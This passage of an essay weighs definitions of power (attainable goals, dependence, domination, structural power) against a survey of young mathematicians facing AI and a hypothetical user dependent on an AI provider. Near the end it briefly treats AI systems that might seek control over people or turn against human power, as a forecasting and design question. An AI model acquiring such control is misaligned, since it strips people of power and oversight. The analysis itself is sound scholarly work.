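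Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that about 70% of young mathematicians surveyed said their probability of continuing in academic mathematics after their current position had fallen "over the last couple of months", while 9% said it had risen. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* adds that 76.3% of those who answered a question about jobs expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track post, while 6.9% expected the opposite.

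The respondents volunteered, so they do not represent all young mathematicians, as Brandenberger and her colleagues acknowledge. Worried people may have been more willing to answer. If people whose chances had fallen were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 54%, not 70%. The timing may instead have lowered the share, because almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and everyone answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

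AI may not be the only cause either. Powell (2026), in *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S*, reports that fewer young researchers across the sciences are planning academic careers, amid changes in American policy on research funding and international students. The question about continuing measured only the direction of the change, so it can't show how many people will leave.

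A fall in someone's chance of staying is also not necessarily a loss of power. The chance is the product of two others:

P(stays) = P(wants to stay) × P(can stay if she wants to)

Suppose a student has a 90% chance of wanting to stay in research and a 40% chance of finding a post if she does, so her chance of staying is 36%. If her chance of finding a post halves, her chance of staying falls to 18%. The same happens if she becomes half as likely to want to stay. She has lost power over her career in the first case, but in the second she may only have changed her mind. The survey contains evidence of both changes, since most respondents expected jobs to be harder to get and 77% felt less motivated to do research.

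### What each concept of power finds in the survey

Young mathematicians have probably gained power if power is measured by counting attainable goals. Suppose a student could once prove 8 kinds of result and can now prove 32, while her chance of finding a job has fallen from 40% to 20%. Her power on Heitzig and Potham's measure rises from about 3 bits to 5, and her worse job prospects reduce it by only about 0.005 bits.

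This result depends on treating proofs as the goals that matter. DeepTech reports that respondents chose mathematics mainly to understand a field deeply and to create or appreciate beauty, with solving problems third. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was about 17 million lines of computer code. It satisfies someone who wanted to know whether the hypothesis is true, but understanding why it is true may take years more work.

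Barry's distinction between luck and decisiveness may also help to explain why 76.5% of those who answered would be dissatisfied if an AI solved a problem they had worked on. Suppose the student once had a 50% chance of seeing a theorem proved if she worked on it, and a 10% chance if she did not. With AI available to everybody, the figures might be 95% and 90%. Her chance of success would nearly double, but her decisiveness, the difference her work makes, would fall from 40 percentage points to 5, because someone else would probably prove the theorem anyway.

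An assessor interested in power over others would look at hiring committees and journals, which decide what kind of work leads to a career. Harlev wants them to announce immediately which activities they will reward. Etingof and Gerovitch propose that committees rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations, and less on papers alone. That makes sense when papers are so easy to produce. But it could also give committees more power over candidates, because a rejected candidate can point to a list of publications more easily than she can challenge someone's impression of a conversation.

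It is harder to say who has power over the students' use of AI. Among respondents who use it for research, more than half dislike doing so, yet over 60% pay for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents pay $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind. If so, nobody is making them subscribe in Dahl's sense, but Hayward would say the competition itself limits their choices.

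The survey's results best fit the idea of power as dependence. One respondent asked whether a university would rather spend $40,000 a year on a postdoc or $2,000 on AI for a professor. Some students said that when they took a problem to their supervisors, the supervisors often told them to ask the AI. Universities still need teachers, and DeepTech expects this need to protect young mathematicians for a few years.

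Established mathematicians can gain the same abilities with much less to fear. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI "a fantastic tool" for him at this stage of his career, and has used it to prove new theorems. A measure of what people can prove would not distinguish him from a postdoc with the same tools but no permanent job.

The effect on power-with is less clear. Some respondents have stopped discussing unfinished work because a colleague could give the problem to an AI. One research group shared a problem with a visitor on the understanding that they would all work on it without AI. A few days later the visitor sent them an AI-generated proof. But the mathematician who used ChatGPT's method for the Monster group invited his rivals to write a joint paper, so AI does not have to end cooperation.

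Republican theorists would ask who controls the tools. In November OpenAI expanded its free access programme to as many as 200,000 researchers. The programme lets them do more, but a researcher who comes to rely on it is exposed to the company's decisions, much as Ana is. Asking the researcher about her career plans would not reveal this exposure.

Romero takes the survey as a sign of a dying field, though he notes that what people say about their chances may not match what they do. WashU's *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* separates the threat to mathematicians' careers from the threat to the function they serve, such as keeping up standards of proof. The survey is mainly evidence about careers. Mathematics could flourish even if the people who had hoped to do it could no longer make careers in it, and universities could keep employing mathematicians after their work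 had lost its purpose.

A later survey could also be misleading. More than half of the respondents said they would rather leave than spend their careers digesting and explaining AI's proofs. If they do leave, a survey in 2028 would reach only those who stayed and newcomers who had expected such work. Most of them might be content, even if academic posts were as scarce as ever.

Anyone who repeated the exercise for translators or programmers would need different data for each definition:

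| Definition of power | Data an assessor would need | Effect it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the goals one has | What people want, and what they get through their own efforts | Wants that have shrunk; abilities nobody has used yet |
| Ability to achieve many possible goals | A list of goals, with weights and the chance of attaining each | Who could take those abilities away |
| Power over others, as exercised | Whose behaviour changed, and how likely the change was without the other party | New abilities that control nobody; unused power |
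| Dependence | What each side needs, its alternatives and the cost of switching | Threats from people who supply nothing |
| Domination | What each party could do to others, and what outside check would stop it | Losses that involve no power to interfere |
| Structural power | How rules and positions change the options of whole groups | Which individuals could have acted differently |

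## Whether to repair the goal-based definition or use several concepts

If power is the ability to attain many possible goals, Ana has gained power since she started using the assistant, though she is now vulnerable to her provider's decisions. Someone who finds this conclusion incomplete could repair the definition to account for her vulnerability, or keep it for the questions it answers well and use other concepts for the rest. The repairs deserve a fair test because a single definition would be simpler to use and harder to manipulate.

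### Counting only secure abilities

One way to repair the definition, following Barry's and Dowding's tests of power, is to count an ability only if the person would still have it if other people wanted different things. Under a strict version of this test, Ana has the ability to do 2 kinds of project, and the slave with the kindly master has hardly any power.

This makes the definition resemble a theory of non-domination. In his preface for Circus Bazaar, Lukes says that freedom as non-domination is robust to changes in how friendly or hostile others are, so that doors are open and "the doorkeepers are restrained". Suppose everyone else is equally likely to be friendly or hostile. The slave keeps his savings only if his master is friendly, which is half the time. A free man loses his only if his neighbour is hostile and a policeman, a prosecutor and a judge would all let the neighbour take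 them. The chance of that is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, so he keeps his savings 15 times out of 16. Legal protection therefore counts under this test even if everybody is friendly today.

But the two theories still differ. Republicans object to other people's power to interfere, while Dowding's test also discounts help that others are free to withhold, such as a stranger's willingness to give directions. Republicans also care about who controls the interference. The man who gave his friend the key to his alcohol cabinet cannot get a drink tonight if she keeps her promise, so by Dowding's test he lacks the power to get one. Pettit would say she does not dominate him, because she is following his instructions.

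The test also has trouble with people whose power consists in what others want. Abizadeh describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out without being told, and a charismatic prophet whose admirers serve her in the same way. If the henchmen obey out of fear, the godfather can keep his power when one of them stops wanting to serve him, because the others would punish the traitor. The prophet has no such protection if her followers stop admiring her. She has little power by Dowding's test, even though she might be able to start a war tomorrow.

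A strict version that counts only secure abilities has an even odder result. Ana would have 2 kinds of project with or without the assistant, so under this definition the provider would take no power from her by cutting her off. The repair was supposed to show how exposed she is, but it excludes the abilities she stands to lose.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests a milder change, in which designers could make an AI system plan as if it had a small chance of breaking down or of turning into a system that tries to reduce human power. The AI system would then have a reason not to let people depend on it too much. With a 5% chance of a breakdown, Heitzig and Potham's formula for uncertain futures gives Ana about 3.8 bits of power if she has kept her old skills and 3.6 bits if they have faded. Without that chance, it gives her 4 bits in both cases. These figures set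 the formula's parameters to 1 and consider only a single moment.

Discounting insecure abilities by the probability of losing them is better than leaving them out. But someone has to choose that probability, and a company confident in its own product will choose a low one.

### Adding goals about other people

A second repair still counts the goals a person can attain but adds relational ones, such as not being at another person's mercy. This has little effect on Ana's score, because she can stop depending on the provider whenever she likes by cancelling her subscription. Independence is therefore attainable both before and after she subscribes.

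Ana cannot keep all 16 kinds of project and also be independent. We could therefore count combinations, as Carter and Kramer do for freedom. Before she had the assistant, she could complete 4 kinds of project while depending on no provider, and now she can complete only 2 that way. This count shows her loss, but if we add it to the number of kinds of project she can complete, her total still rises, from 4 + 4 = 8 to 16 + 2 = 18. The loss is visible only if we report the combinations separately, which amounts to using two measures.

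Including the goal of not being at anyone's mercy could also make the definition circular, a problem Parietti finds in most definitions of power. Being at someone's mercy means being in their power, so the definition would partly define power as the ability to stay out of other people's power. We can avoid the circle by describing the goal in other terms, such as having an account that nobody can close without a month's notice and an appeal. But to write that description, we first have to know what makes a relationship one of domination.

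The definition can never be wrong if we can add a goal whenever it gives an unwelcome answer. Anyone who complains of losing status, privacy or a say in politics has lost the ability to achieve the goal of having that thing. This is true, but it does not help an assessor decide which losses to look for. Adding goals is informative only if she chooses them all before she sees the results.

Relational goals also cause a problem when one person's goal is to rule another. Suppose 101 people can each attain 64 goals, one of which is to have no ruler. One of them then takes control of the other 100. Each subject can now attain 63 goals, while the ruler can attain 164, because running each subject's life counts as a new goal. By Heitzig and Potham's formula for total power, with ξ set to 1, the total falls by only about 0.01 bits. If the ruler then gives every subject two new ringtones to choose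 from, each subject can attain 65 goals, and the total is about 0.03 bits higher than before the takeover.

We could refuse to count the goal of ruling others. That would be reasonable when judging whether the society is good, but it would imply that the ruler gained no power by taking control of 100 people. We would also lose one of the definition's main advantages, that people can measure power before they agree on whether it is legitimate.

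Abizadeh's case of a devout tyrant shows how broadly the idea of a goal can be applied. The tyrant cares only about obeying his religious adviser and is indifferent to his subjects, whose well-being depends entirely on what he does. To explain why he counts as exercising power over their lives, Abizadeh supposes that he favours his actions being effective, and so indirectly favours all their results. This may be the right account of exercising power. But a tyrant who did not care whether his orders had any effect would be just as dangerous to his subjects.

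### Weighting goals by importance

The third repair gives important goals more weight. The best-known model for this is the capability approach, which Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed. Under this approach, being able to eat properly or take part in politics counts for more than being able to choose between brands of soap.

Sen's work inspired Heitzig and Potham's measure, but they chose to count all goals equally. In a footnote to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, they say that a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile and that an AI would need a deep understanding of meaning to use one.

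Weights easily solve the case of the man who lost the ability to visit his daughter and gained two ringtones. He is worse off if the visits matter more than twice as much as a ringtone, and nobody would deny that they do. Ana's case is harder. Before she subscribed, she could complete 4 kinds of project and safely criticise the provider. Now she can complete 16 kinds but cannot safely criticise it. If each kind of project has a weight of 1 and safe criticism has a weight of w, her score has gone from 4 + w to 16, so she has lost power if w is greater than 12. The provider might set w at 1, while a hospital that relies on translators to report errors might set it at 50.

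So the result depends on who sets the weights. Ana could set her own, but people who have lived with few options may undervalue what they lack, as Sen's widows apparently did. Nussbaum proposed a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's political and material environment. She argued that governments should secure each one up to a threshold, and that plenty of one cannot make up for too little of another. Sen was reluctant to endorse a fixed list drawn up by theorists and preferred to leave the choice to public discussion. Public discussion is fairer, but people who already have power can influence it.

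Sen also accepted that some comparisons have no answer. We could say that a person's power has risen only if it rises under every weighting that people find reasonable after discussion. By this standard, the father has clearly lost power, and Ana's case remains undecided. This avoids forcing an answer, but it is of little use to the designers of an AI system that needs a number for every situation.

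Even if people agreed on how to weight goals, the result would not be a good measure of power for every purpose. A general's ability to destroy a city is certainly power, but it is not on Nussbaum's list and contributes nothing to a good life. Weighting goals by how much they matter to people's lives turns the definition into a measure of how well placed people are to live good lives. That is often what we want to know, but not when we are predicting who would win a war.

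### Different questions about the same general

Morriss's three purposes, practical, moral and evaluative, each call for their own notion of power. Suppose a general can destroy a city by giving an order. A neighbouring state deciding whether to arm itself has a practical purpose. It needs to know what the general could do, which requires no moral weights. A court has a moral purpose, so it examines his choices, including whether he gave the order and whether he could have refused to. A citizen drafting a constitution has an evaluative purpose and asks whether anyone should have the ability to destroy a city this way. That question would be worth asking even if the general never did anything.

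Lukes thinks the moral purpose should be divided further, because political responsibility is not the same as blame. In their dialogue, Hayward and Lukes discuss New Orleans two years after Hurricane Katrina, when a housing shortage had nearly doubled rents. A spokesman for the federal emergency agency said that finding somewhere to live was "the individual's responsibility". The director of a group of charities replied that most of the affordable housing had been lost because of badly designed federal levees, so the federal government had a duty to help. She was assigning blame, but Lukes points out that officials can also have a duty, because of their office, to solve problems they did nothing to cause.

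Hayward's example of American suburbs shows why evaluation needs a different concept of power from blame. Most people would blame a landlord who refused Black tenants, but not a family that moved to the suburbs for better schools. Yet many such moves, together with the departure of industry, shrank the cities' tax base just as large numbers of African Americans were arriving from the rural South in need of affordable homes. Someone looking only for people to blame would miss most of this.

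### A family of concepts

In *Power: a 'family resemblance' concept*, the social theorist Mark Haugaard (2010) argues that Lukes's idea of an essentially contested concept does not go far enough. Haugaard thinks people who define power differently may be using different members of a family of concepts, rather than competing over the correct definition, as they would be if power were essentially contested. His family includes power-to, power-over, empowerment, legitimate power and domination. The idea of family resemblance comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that chess, football and patience are all games although no single feature seems to make them so.

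He denies that this means "anything goes", because people still have to show that each usage is a useful tool. He thinks the worst confusion comes from moving between sociological analysis and normative political theory without noticing that the word has changed meaning. For example, a researcher might report that an AI tool "empowers" nurses because it lets them interpret more scans, and a minister might then cite that finding as evidence that nurses have more say in how hospitals are run.

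Parietti rejects this pluralism. He thinks all uses of the word "power" refer to possibility, as opposed to necessity, and that power over somebody counts as power only if it is the power to do or obtain something. He also distrusts building concepts to serve some further end. But he accepts that we would learn nothing about the facts from the correct concept, which would only help us avoid errors. In *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, Dowding similarly defends power as a simple notion that covers different things in different contexts.

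The disagreement therefore matters less in practice than it appears. Even if power is always a kind of possibility, an assessor has to decide whether to study what Ana can do, what the provider can do to her, or what she would lose by leaving.

### Does every definition carry values?

Some political scientists hope for a definition of power that people with opposed politics could share. Lukes and Haglund think this is impossible because every conception of power reflects a moral and political viewpoint. They give their criticism of Dowding's account of luck as an example.

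Dowding, in *Why should we care about the definition of power?*, accepts that definitions can carry values, but he wants concepts of power to be as free of moral content as possible. People would then have to state their moral disagreements openly instead of building them into the definitions.

Both are partly right. The choice of what to measure depends on values, but people with different values can still agree on the measurements. A libertarian and a trade unionist can agree that Ana can complete 16 kinds of project with the assistant and 2 without it, and that the provider can close her account without giving a reason. They will disagree about which of these facts to emphasize.

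### Defining power before or after studying it

Dowding also doubts that a definition should come first. He told Boag in an interview for New Philosopher that scientists studied certain phenomena before they arrived at a definition of energy. He does not object to adopting a definition for one analysis, provided nobody claims that it holds everywhere.

Pansardi replies that we still need a concept of power, and that Dowding cannot replace it with an account of people's resources. In a chapter titled *Power*, Morriss and Pansardi argue that political scientists should think carefully about what power is if they are to study how it is distributed.

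Dowding's advice works when researchers can keep returning to the same phenomena, but it is riskier when the definition determines which evidence they collect. The index proposed by Kim and colleagues covers only power that somebody exercises, so ten years of data would contain no record of what AI companies could have done but did not, and later analysis could not recover that information. Researchers would do better to start with a provisional definition, collect some evidence that it does not require, and revise the definition if that evidence turns out to matter.

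### Picking the concept that suits the conclusion

If there are several concepts of power, people may choose whichever one gives the answer they want. For example, a company could claim that its users have gained power because they can do more, while its critics could claim that those users have lost power because many would struggle to leave. With a single definition, even a flawed one, everyone would at least use the same standard.

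The usual reply is that analysts should state their purpose first, much as medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial before it begins, which makes it harder to switch to a more flattering one later. If a company says it is assessing whether AI leaves people less exposed to others' control, a list of new features does not answer that question.

This does not remove the problem, because a company can also choose a convenient purpose. But readers can judge a purpose more easily than a formula. Telling voters that AI will empower everyone is a claim about what kind of society they will live in, so a count of abilities is not enough to support it.

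Dowding adds that pluralism does not make all definitions equally good. Some can be useful in different contexts without competing, but when definitions do compete, the better one belongs to the theory that explains more. His example of British farmers, from the interview with Boag, shows how definitions might compete. Farmers were only about 2% of voters after the Second World War and were not concentrated in marginal seats, yet governments of both parties often did what they wanted. Dowding thinks the farmers were lucky, because food production was strategically important and the government shared their interests. Someone else might say that their lobbying gave them power. If they had kept getting their way after the government's interests changed, that would be evidence against his explanation.

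### Predicting, holding responsible and judging

The possible-goals version, without moral weights, is the best starting point for predicting what a goal-directed AI will seek. Control over people should count in full as a means to other ends, however objectionable it is. In his preface for Circus Bazaar, Lukes attributes social power only to humans, not to machines or algorithms. That restriction may suit a theory of accountability, but a forecaster needs to know what an AI system will try to acquire, whatever we call it. She should also ask how much the system needs people's work, because Bales argued that this affects whether it would try to control them.

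To assign responsibility, we need to know who could have acted differently and what they could have foreseen. In one of Abizadeh's cases, an assassin watches a rival and plans to shoot the victim himself if the rival fails. The rival succeeds, so the watcher doesn't shoot. He did not cause the death, but he made sure that it would happen. Suppose one company releases an AI system that puts thousands of people out of work, and a second was ready to release the same system if the first had held back. Only the first caused the job losses, so it bears more responsibility. But a regulator who wanted to prevent the next round of job losses would have to restrain both companies.

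Judging whether a society with AI is well ordered requires several concepts. We want to know whether people can do the things that matter most, who could take those abilities away, what people could do in response, and which rules limit them without anyone having decided that they should. The answers can conflict. In the country where AI does all the work, people have £80,000 a year and can do far more than before, but they have lost most of their influence over the government.

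Even if we use several concepts, we still have to judge whether the income makes up for the lost leverage. One person may think it does, and another may think nothing could. They disagree about what a good society is. If we combined income and leverage into one index, they would still disagree, but about how much weight to give each.
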